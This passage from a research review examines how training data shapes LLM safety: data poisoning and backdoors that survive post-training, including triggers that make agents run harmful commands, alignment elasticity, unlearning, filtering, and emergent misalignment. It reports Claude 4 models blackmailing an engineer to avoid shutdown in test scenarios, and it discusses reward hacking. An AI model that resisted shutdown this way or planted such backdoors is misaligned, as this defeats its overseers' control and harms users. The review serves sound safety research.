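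| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Lasted through post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Yes, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating a confidential prompt | Yes | Yes, most clearly in larger models |
| Favouring one product, or a false answer, in comparisons | No | Yes |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No |

The gibberish backdoor lasted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. After post-training, the poisoned models' responses to harmful requests were no less safe than those of unpoisoned models by the researchers' measure, but the trigger still often made them incoherent.

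Souly and colleagues found that further training mostly removed the language switch. As a stand-in for safety training, they taught poisoned models to answer German questions in English. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and with Pythia the rate fell almost to zero. This is consistent with the persistence of gibberish, because the behaviours were different and the corrective examples directly targeted the choice of language.

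The same distinction may explain the results in the table. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but not to write sensibly after an unknown trigger. Post-training may therefore remove a planted behaviour more reliably when it teaches the opposite response in similar situations. Removal is still not guaranteed, since Zhang and colleagues report that Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that safety training failed to remove backdoors they had fine-tuned into models.

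Backdoors can also survive the training that turns a model into an agent, a system that acts by running commands or using other software. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus so that a trigger would make the agent run a harmful command. They then applied clean fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. With one kind of trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command in 51% of single attempts. Given 32 attempts per prompt, it ran the command at least once on 93% of prompts. The backdoor was not apparent from the model's performance on ordinary tasks.

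In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), researchers used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor in an agent. Ordinary fine-tuning then cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 49% in a 3-billion-parameter one. The final stage, reinforcement learning, did not remove the backdoor, and the rates afterwards were 44% and 55%.

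Clean training can apparently deactivate a backdoor without erasing it. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, then continued with clean preference training. Both DPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning, brought the trigger's success rate close to zero. They then repeated the process with some poisoned preference data. In the PPO runs, poisoning either stage alone had almost no effect, but poisoning both brought the behaviour back in the larger models. Adding a clean DPO stage between the two poisoned ones largely prevented this.

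### When clean data strengthens the poison

The effect of poisoned examples depends on the clean data as well as on their number. In some fine-tuning experiments, clean data makes a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained a German word. Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up a trait from another copy of itself through data unrelated to that trait.

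The new model never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name, without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. The same number of updates on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone still produced no German, so longer training doesn't explain the change. Twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

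The effect also appeared without any hidden signal from another model. One experiment used 600 poisoned examples in which a user, again called Michael, asked for the name of a bird and received an obsolete one. Models trained only on these examples adopted a 19th-century persona in at most 10% of their answers to Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users received bird names still in use, the rate rose to 72% in one model and 77% in another.

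Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples resolve an ambiguity. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the task always occur together, so the model can attribute the trait to either. It attributes the trait mainly to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and later questions on other subjects do not bring the trait out. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In their simple regression model, the share of the trait that appears on prompts with the trigger is

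L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n_c))

where nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the two tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger, with c much larger. Suppose a is 50, c is 1,500, and the tasks are identical. With 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% with no clean data, 63% with 5,000 clean examples and 76% with 100,000. Clarke and colleagues chose these constants for illustration, so the match with the measured 72% is not evidence for the model.

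Tests of the regression model's other predictions are more informative. Removing the names from all the examples reduced the German answers to zero in each of nine settings. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions had the same effect, so the contrast has to come from a similar task. But the regression model does not explain why one model learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data. It also does not account for why more clean data began to weaken the backdoor once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average.

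Clean data can therefore compete with a planted behaviour, but it can also show the model when the behaviour applies. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning datasets also contained this kind of contrast. The datasets for harmful requests had equal numbers of refused requests without the trigger and poisoned requests with it, and the datasets for the language switch included ordinary questions answered in English. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned only small models and did not test pretraining.

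### Why the number can matter more than the share

One explanation is that common examples interfere little with what the model learns about a distinctive trigger. If a phrase never appears in ordinary text, training on that text doesn't directly teach the model to continue the phrase differently from the harmful documents.

This predicts that the poisoned share of the data should matter more when there is no trigger, and one experiment fits that prediction. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on data that subtly shifted the models' opinions, such as making Catholicism their favourite religion. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones had as strong an effect as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, which doubled the number of poisoned examples but kept their share at 40%. The behaviour and the kind of data also differed from those in the backdoor experiments,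 so the missing trigger may not be the only reason for this result.

General damage to a model also depends on the share of its pretraining data that is corrupted. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the data and found that perplexity on clean text rose roughly as a power of the corrupted share. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, whereas in a smooth model of learning the damage would normally grow as the square of the share.

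Halder and colleagues show that heavy-tailed data could allow a few harmful documents to change a model's behaviour. Limiting the influence of extreme examples can protect a learner from corrupted ones, but in heavy-tailed data the extreme examples also carry useful information. In one version of their theory, the damage grows as the corrupted share of the data raised to the power q/(q + 2), where a smaller q means a heavier tail. With q = 2, reducing the corrupted share by a factor of 100 reduces the damage by only a factor of 10. The exact result is for a form of linear regression, and its extension to language models is a hypothesis.

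Rarity alone does not make a trigger effective. Hu and colleagues compared a string that does not occur in ordinary text with a family of ordinary-looking file paths. In 32 attempts per prompt, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the harmful command at least once for 93% of prompts with the paths and 10% of prompts with the rare string. However, the prompts with paths asked for help setting up software, where such a command is more natural, while those with the rare string asked for unrelated tasks. None of these studies tested the effect of rarity directly by keeping the behaviour and prompts the same and varying how often the trigger appears in clean text.

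Larger models may also learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution in their larger corpora. In the agent experiments, where every model had the same amount of text and the same poisoned share, success with the file paths rose from 13% at 0.6 billion parameters to 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. This supports the idea that model size matters, but size cannot fully explain the gibberish results, because the backdoor worked about equally well when Souly and colleagues kept model size fixed and changed the amount of clean text fourfold.

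It probably also matters that the behaviour is simple. The 250 documents all teach one rule, and each contains hundreds of gibberish tokens that reinforce it. A fact takes up only a few tokens in each document that states it, and learning one person's birthday does not help the model predict another's. The reasoning behind threshold frequency implies that using a little capacity for the gibberish rule would lower the loss far more than using it for an equally rare fact.

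The numbers needed for different behaviours point the same way:

| Experiment | Behaviour | Too few | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 100 | 250 |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Switching language | – | 50–90 |
| SilentCall, fine-tuning | Making a hidden tool call | Under 750 | Usually about 1,000 |
| Hu and colleagues, pretraining | Running a harmful command | 250 | Not established |

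*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs in which researchers varied the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data separately. The share did not predict whether an attack succeeded, and no attack with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half of the data. So even when the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, an attack may still need hundreds of them.

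The agent results show less clearly whether the poisoned share of the corpus matters. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, single runs succeeded on 0.6%, 21% and 0.8% of prompts as the model and corpus grew together. Even repeated runs of the same experiment, at a higher dose, gave widely different results. Hu and colleagues measured these rates after post-training, so a rate of zero could mean that the model never learned the behaviour or that post-training suppressed it. Comparing the studies supports the idea that simpler behaviours are easier to implant, but nobody has tested this by varying only the complexity of the behaviour.

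### Planted triggers and naturally rare behaviours

Planted behaviours are unusually easy to learn because researchers pair a recognisable trigger with a consistent response. Natural examples of a rare situation are often less uniform. For instance, people describe a rare medical problem in many ways and receive different advice. The number of documents in a poisoning experiment therefore does not indicate how many pieces of bad medical advice would make a model dangerous.

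The experiments apply more closely to natural text in which a distinctive feature consistently accompanies a particular behaviour, such as a website where every post in a certain format contains the same kind of unsafe code. A trigger does not have to be one exact phrase. The agents in Hu and colleagues' experiment responded almost equally often to file paths from the poisoned documents and to new paths of the same kind.

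Such combinations could also arise during a developer's own training. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from the outputs of several specialised models. If one of the specialised models has an unwanted trait, its speciality could act as the trigger, and the other models' outputs could provide the contrast.

They tested another possible route using examples of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a task's scoring rule without doing the task properly. The examples came with an instruction to do whatever passed the scoring, a technique meant to stop the habit from spreading to other situations. When the training data was 20% reward-hacking examples and 80% ordinary answers, 15.7% of the model's responses to unrelated questions were misaligned if the same instruction was present. The rate was 6.7% after training on the reward-hacking examples alone and 4.3% before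 this training. With a similar instruction that did not mention reward hacking, the rate rose from 5.0% before training to 9.5% after.

These experiments show that a model can learn to tie an unwanted behaviour to a prompt feature that no attacker chose. They do not measure how often ordinary training data pair a distinctive feature with a consistent response in enough examples for this to happen.

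## Why is behaviour learned from frequent data hard to remove by fine-tuning?

A planted backdoor can survive post-training because ordinary examples never contain its trigger. Developers can easily collect examples of common behaviours and change them by fine-tuning, but the behaviours often return after a little further training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this tendency elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that models drift back towards their pretraining because there is so much more pretraining data than alignment data, the examples that teach a model to be safe and helpful.

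### Training as compression

The argument starts from the fact that lowering a model's loss on a dataset is the same as compressing the dataset better. If the model gives a token a probability of p, a suitable code can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten.

Ji and colleagues imagine one model compressing three datasets together: the pretraining data D₁, the alignment data D₂ and some later fine-tuning data D₃. They picture the possible texts as a branching tree, which a larger model can capture to a greater depth. Within that depth, the model gives each text the probability

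p = (|D₁|p₁ + |D₂|p₂ + |D₃|p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

where |D₁| is the size of the first dataset, p₁ is how often the text occurs in it, and so on. They also assume that the probabilities of texts in all three datasets follow the same Pareto distribution.

Let k be |D₁|/|D₂|, the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. By the theorem, when k is large and D₃ is small, adding to D₃ changes the model's fit to the alignment data about k times as much as its fit to the pretraining data, apart from a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches both but the stiffer one stretches less.

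Suppose the pretraining data is k = 10,000 times the size of the alignment data. In the pretraining data, 1% of replies to harmful requests are refusals, and in the alignment data all of them are. A model trained on both refuses with a probability of (10,000 × 0.01 + 1)/10,001, or 1.01%. Now add a third dataset, a tenth the size of the alignment data, in which every reply complies. The loss on the alignment data rises by about 0.00001, and the loss on the pretraining data falls by about 0.000000001. The rise is 10,000 times as large as the fall, as the theorem predicts.

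The example also shows two problems with the theory. First, the theory accounts for the sizes of the training datasets but not their order, so its "aligned" model hardly refuses harmful requests. A real aligned model would refuse most of them, because its alignment training came last. Second, the theory predicts changes far too small to notice, whereas in experiments a few hundred examples can undo much of a model's alignment.

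The theorem also wrongly implies that the two fits move the same way. In the example, one improves while the other gets worse. This is because the model starts out as the best possible one for the first two datasets combined. A small change can't lower their total loss, so any improvement on one must be offset by a worse fit to the other. The factor of k arises because the total weights each dataset by its size. The proof gets a different answer because it drops a term as large as those it keeps. If the third dataset contained only refusals, both changes would reverse, so the factor of k doesn't make a return to pretraining behaviour any more likely than a move away from it.

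The heavy tail contributes little to this explanation. Ji and colleagues describe the Pareto assumption as the main limitation of their theory, and their proof requires a large exponent, which means a fairly light tail. But the cancelling argument works for data with any distribution, and the theory depends on one dataset being much larger than another.

### Do models spring back?

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, either positive film reviews or safe answers. They then fine-tuned the models on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite behaviour. Models that had seen more examples of the desired behaviour scored higher at first, but their scores then dropped faster and ended up lower. The decline levelled off after the steep drop.

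Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the drop was steeper in the larger models. It was also steeper in versions of TinyLlama that had seen more pretraining text, both between 0.1 and 1 trillion tokens and between 2 and 3 trillion. These results fit a pull towards pretraining, but the second round of training directly taught the opposite behaviour, so larger and longer-trained models may have produced the same curves by learning new examples faster.

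In another experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three successive checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones and vice versa. Training later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly (0.2320 against 0.2327 in one case). Training loss also depends on how predictable the target text is, so the loss may have been lower just because the earlier checkpoints wrote simpler answers.

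Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, repeated the reversal on newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Safety training wore off quickly, however long it had lasted. Harmful behaviour that they had trained into models wore off just as readily when they switched to harmless data. Their explanation does not involve the size of the pretraining data. In its simplest form, the pull on a model is

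−s × A + (1 − s) × B

where s is the probability of an aligned answer and a negative value means a pull away from alignment. A measures how concentrated the aligned answers are: it is the sum of the squared probabilities of the next token, given that the answer will be aligned. B is the same for other answers. Suppose s is 0.9 and B is 0.1. If every aligned answer begins with the same word, A is 1 and the pull is −0.89. If ten opening words are equally likely, A is 0.1 and the pull is only −0.08.

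To test this, Huang, Chen and Dong trained models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to answers in many styles. Starting from the same level of safety, models trained on the narrower sets lost it faster. This happened even when the second round of training used general instructions unrelated to safety, so the models weren't just learning harmful answers. The researchers did not measure the pull directly, which is impractical in a large model, but the results suggest that developers should use varied examples in safety training.

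They also found that reversing a behaviour doesn't remove all the effects of training on it. They trained models on a behaviour, reversed it until the models scored about the same as before, then trained them on it again. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. A pull towards pretraining can't explain this on its own, because the models started the last round with about the same scores. A model can therefore look fully corrected and still need only a few steps of training to misbehave again.

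None of these experiments varied how often the behaviour itself appeared in pretraining. That is easier to do with facts.

### Unlearning frequent facts

Unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested whether frequent knowledge is harder to unlearn. They trained small GPT-2 models (20 million to 210 million parameters) on biographies of 10,000 invented people. One sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the others, in varied wording. The models also saw questions and answers about half the people, which taught them to answer questions about the rest.

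By the end of training, the models could complete almost any biography and answered about 80% of the new questions, whether the person appeared often or rarely in the training data. Krishnan and colleagues then made them unlearn one kind of detail, such as employers, for either the common or the rare group. The main method was gradient ascent, which reverses the usual update to raise the loss on the chosen answers. Ordinary training on other people's details limited the damage to the rest of the models' knowledge.

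The smallest model retained more about common people than rare people, but the targeted questions didn't show this, since its accuracy on them fell below 20% for both groups. When the researchers gave it the start of a biography to continue, it kept about 20 percentage points more of its accuracy for the common people. Frequency probably caused the difference, because the researchers had set the frequencies themselves and the models initially knew both groups well.

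The gap between the two tests was wider in larger models, which became worse at answering the targeted questions but remained better at completing the biographies. A second method, which also lowers the probability of the unwanted answer, gave similar results. Training the models to answer "I don't know" stopped them from answering the questions but did not remove the knowledge, as their accuracy on biographies never fell below 98% for either group.

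Krishnan and colleagues found the same pattern in OLMo 7B, whose training text is public. They tested capitals, book authors and a mixed set of facts, and measured each fact's frequency by counting how often its two parts appeared close together in that text. The common facts were at least 100 times as frequent as the rare ones. The model lost the rare facts faster for the same damage to the rest of the model. Even after it stopped giving the common answers, its scores for classifying them as true or false stayed at 99% or more of their starting level. This evidence is weaker than that from the biographies, because well-known countries and books differ from obscure ones in more than frequency.

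Frequent knowledge also seems harder to remove by methods other than fine-tuning on new behaviour, though facts with many links to other facts may be an exception. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) found that directly editing a model's weights did less damage to common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, though it ranked them by a proxy for frequency. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), by contrast, the facts with the most links to other facts were the easiest to recall before gradient ascent and the least likely to survive it. The suggested reason is that linked facts share weights, so each step to remove one also damages the others. Frequent facts usually have many links, so frequency may protect them less when a developer removes a whole connected subject than when they remove isolated facts.

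The two tests in the biography experiment disagree because a model can fail to state a fact it still stores. According to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), training on new facts quickly blocks access to all the old ones together, then slowly erodes them one by one. In some of its experiments, the same fine-tuning that had blocked access to the old facts later restored it, without showing the model those facts again.

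Behaviour can also return after unlearning. According to *RepSelect* (2026), several methods seemed to remove a model's tendency to assist with cruelty to animals, but almost all of it came back after one pass through the training examples. Tests can also make unlearning look easier than it is if they use facts that the model learned only in fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) points out that such facts are relatively isolated from the rest of a model's knowledge, so reversing the fine-tuning may be enough to remove them.

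### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to control

If fine-tuning can't reliably remove what a model learned in pretraining, developers could remove the unwanted text before training starts. But *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising it, even though they also generated less of it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that some toxic text can even help. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text, and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, until these made up 0% to 25% of the data. More toxic text made the untreated models more toxic, as one would expect. Once the researchers tried to suppress the toxicity, however, the models that had seen some of it did better. These are toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for text written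 in response to one set of prompts:

| Treatment | Clean data only | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO (training on pairs of answers) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means finding a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushing the activity away from it as the model writes. Strong steering harmed the model trained on toxic text more than the clean model, raising its loss on ordinary text to 3.23, compared with 2.88. But with medium steering, the model trained on toxic text had a toxicity score of 8.2 and a loss of 2.85, making it far less toxic than the clean model at about the same loss. With steering, the benefit of adding toxic text peaked at around 10% toxic text.

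The explanation involves superposition, the overlap between stored features. Li and colleagues measure a feature's entanglement by its largest overlap with any other feature. In a tiny network, a rare feature became less entangled as they added more examples of it. If toxicity is rare in the training data, the direction that represents it probably overlaps with those of harmless features, so suppressing it would damage them too. In the larger models, simple classifiers also detected toxicity from the models' internal activity more accurately when the training data included the forum posts.

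A strong, separate representation is easy to find and suppress, and it may also be hard to erase. That could explain both this result and the finding that frequent knowledge is harder to unlearn. Li and colleagues measured toxicity straight after suppressing it and did not test whether it would return more easily after further fine-tuning.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Filtering works much better for some kinds of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after removing documents that might contain biology relevant to weapons. Their stricter filter used a keyword list and removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models scored close to chance when they had to judge answers to questions about this biology without seeing the alternatives side by side, and their general abilities did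 not suffer.

The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid a safeguard that the researchers had added to an unfiltered model after pretraining.

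The filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding a post-training safeguard largely prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when a model was both fine-tuned and given such a passage. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with false information about the subject, which gave no clear benefit over filtering and sometimes raised the models' scores.

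They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. A laboratory technique depends on details that appear in few documents, and a model that has never seen them can't easily work them out. But a model can put an insult together from ordinary language, without needing any particular document. Removing toxic text therefore makes a model worse at recognising toxicity but doesn't stop it from producing toxic text. This is a hypothesis, but it fits another of their tests, in which models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxicity were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning.

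### Adding examples of good behaviour

Developers can also add text that shows the behaviour they want. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this for a kind of situation that is rare in ordinary text, in which an AI system has to choose between a safe action and one that serves its own ends. They wrote over 4,000 questions that each offered such a choice. For about 2,700 of them, they used other models to generate thousands of documents, including news articles and stories, about AI systems in similar situations. They then pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters and measured how often each chose the harmful action:

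| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% added text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| 1% added text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more, including on questions that the documents did not cover. The added documents often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so they teach the model to recognise that action and avoid it. The filtered model's training data contained few examples of the harmful action or of an AI rejecting it. In this respect the result agrees with the 4chan experiment.

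The benefit of adding good examples to pretraining lasted through post-training. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with added good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained with added bad examples also chose it less often than the ordinary model, perhaps because post-training could target a behaviour the model had seen often. However, Tice and colleagues found that bad examples could have a lasting effect when they came late in pretraining.

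Timing also mattered for good examples. A model given them only in the last 1% of training made a harmful choice 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for a model given them throughout, even though the first model got only about a tenth as many. If only the relative size of datasets mattered, as the elasticity theorem assumes, the first model should have done much worse.

These models only chose between two written options, and Tice and colleagues trained each one once. The post-training data focused on other risks, such as toxic text and requests for dangerous information, so better-targeted post-training might have narrowed the gap. The added text did not protect the models from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

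The choice between these approaches also depends on who controls the finished model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without steering, which would make it more toxic than one trained on clean text. Keeping some toxic text in the training data therefore makes most sense for a model that stays on the developer's own servers. A developer who plans to release the weights has a stronger reason to filter out dangerous knowledge, since users can undo most safeguards added later.

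## Why does safety training fail in situations it rarely covers, and why does it wear off?

Safety training relies on examples, and users will always bring situations that the examples don't cover. Meta's developers called safety a long-tail problem when they built Llama 2 in 2023, because the difficulty comes from a small number of very specific cases. As they added safety examples, up to about 100,000, the most unsafe answers on Meta's own test set gradually disappeared. Such a test set may still miss situations its developers didn't think of.

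### How much can a safety dataset cover?

As an illustration, suppose that situations follow the million-type Zipf distribution used earlier, and that developers draw their safety examples from it at random. This is the missing mass that remains:

| Safety examples | Chance that the next situation is of an unseen type |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 31% |
| 1,000,000 | 15% |

Each tenfold increase in data lowers the chance by only 16 percentage points. Nobody has measured the real distribution of situations, and developers look for dangerous cases instead of sampling at random, so real coverage could be better or worse.

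A model can also behave well in situations it has never seen. Suppose it is always safe in familiar types of situation and safe 99.9% of the time in unfamiliar ones. With 10,000 training examples, it fails about once in 2,100 situations. Ten times as many examples would reduce this to once in 3,200, while making the model fail a tenth as often in unfamiliar situations would reduce it to once in 21,000. Under these assumptions, improving how well safety training generalises prevents more failures than broadening its coverage.

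*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that developers rely on this generalisation whenever they assume good behaviour in training will carry over to real use. It adds that safety training focuses on short interactions, so it does little to prevent bad behaviour in long ones.

### A gap in Claude's training

Anthropic found a gap of this kind in its own models. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report that most of the models' safety training was ordinary chats without agent tools. They conclude that this training had not taught the models how to act in such scenarios, so the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about AI systems in dramatic stories.

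The evidence for this is indirect but consistent. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the harmful actions, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Reinforcement learning also reduced them, so it probably did not cause the problem.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried several kinds of further training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it took the harmful action, averaged over three scenarios:

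| Further training | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar scenarios in which the AI acts safely | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with the AI giving ethical reasons | About 3% |
| 85 million tokens of scenarios with reasons | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face a dilemma | About 1% |

The similar scenarios matched the test situation almost exactly but helped little until the answers included reasons. In the advice data, the user has to make the decision instead of the AI, yet this data worked as well as a dataset 28 times as large about the AI's own dilemmas. The quality of the advice was essential. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's description of its intended character, the rate was 19%.

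Training a model on scenarios that resemble a safety test can even hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on test-like scenarios.

Explaining the reasons for a behaviour may help, because a model can learn different lessons from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained the same preferences for certain cheeses. The first copy's documents attributed them to a taste for affordable things, and the second's to support for American values. The researchers then trained both copies on identical chats about cheese. The first copy came to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second took more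 pro-American political positions.

Using the same method to train models on documents explaining the reasons for accepting replacement, and then on simple conversations, reduced the rate of harmful actions in agent scenarios from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the explanatory documents, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%, respectively. But with up to 80,000 conversations, this simpler training worked about as well in Qwen3-32B, so a large number of examples can sometimes replace explanation.

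### Recognising an unfamiliar request as unsafe

These experiments show that safety training can generalise, but not what happens inside the model when it does. Jain, Lubana and colleagues studied this in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), using a small transformer trained on an artificial language. Each input combined a task with an object, and only the combination determined whether the input was safe, as with "design a bomb" and "design a bicycle".

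Safety training changed the network's weights only slightly, but the change strongly affected inputs that the network represented as unsafe. It had almost no effect on safe inputs, so the two kinds formed separate clusters in the network's internal activity. Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models showed a similar separation.

Jain and colleagues then gave the small network unsafe requests in a form that was absent from its safety data but familiar from earlier training, much like a request in another language. The successful requests produced internal activity similar to that of safe inputs, so the safety change hardly affected them and the network complied. The researchers analysed only successful attacks, but they found that stronger types of attack produced activity closer to that of safe inputs.

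On this account, safe behaviour carries over to a new request when the model represents it as similar to the unsafe requests in its training. The model can therefore refuse a request about a rare subject but answer one about a common danger if it comes in an unusual form. Counting the types of situation in a dataset would not reveal this difference.

### When narrow training spreads bad behaviour

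Generalisation can also spread harmful behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the first demonstration of emergent misalignment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves. Most of the effect disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented nearly the same code as material for a security course (*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 2026), so the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

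One explanation is that the model learns a general character from the data. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models on answers about health, careers and car maintenance, written in the style of a character who was evil, flattered people or made up facts. The models also showed these traits on subjects outside the fine-tuning data. Models trained on the evil answers scored far higher for malicious intent than models trained on incorrect advice, which scored near zero. Training on the evil answers hardly changed the models' general knowledge, whereas training on incorrect advice reduced it.

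This comparison favours the character explanation somewhat, because the score counted only clear intent to harm or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, and the evil answers showed that intent directly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives more direct evidence. It identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised it to as much as 45.4%.

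If one internal disposition influences a model's behaviour in many kinds of situation, training on a few narrow examples can change behaviour far beyond the situations they cover. Such a disposition might also explain why training on advice about users' dilemmas improved Claude's own conduct, although Kutasov and colleagues did not test for one.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found that narrow fine-tuning consistently caused emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models. The misalignment appeared late in fine-tuning, after the models had nearly mastered the narrow task, so stopping earlier could often prevent it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect also varied between questions. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning helped predict how badly it would answer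 that question afterwards.

Earlier safety training seems to offer little protection against emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. But exact comparisons are difficult because many studies use fewer than 50 questions and report only a single rate. Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways.

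### Stock refusals as outliers

Safety training can also wear off during later fine-tuning on harmless data, such as Alpaca or Dolly, two widely used sets of instructions and answers. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations, including elasticity. Two others are that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer and that it changes only a small part of the network.

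Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, suggest that the wording of refusals is part of the problem. They gave two chat models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of answers to harmless instructions but more than 20% of answers to harmful ones. Half the Llama 3 model's answers to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

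Zhang and colleagues call a stock refusal an outlier mode. By this they mean a narrow response pattern that was improbable before safety training and depends little on what the user asked. Natural answers, by contrast, explain what is harmful about the particular request and suggest something else. The researchers compared the gradients that different target answers would produce in Llama 3 8B for the same four harmful prompts:

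| Target answer | Loss | Size of gradient | Cosine similarity to the stock refusal's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed text | 7.09 | 54.4 | 0.30 |
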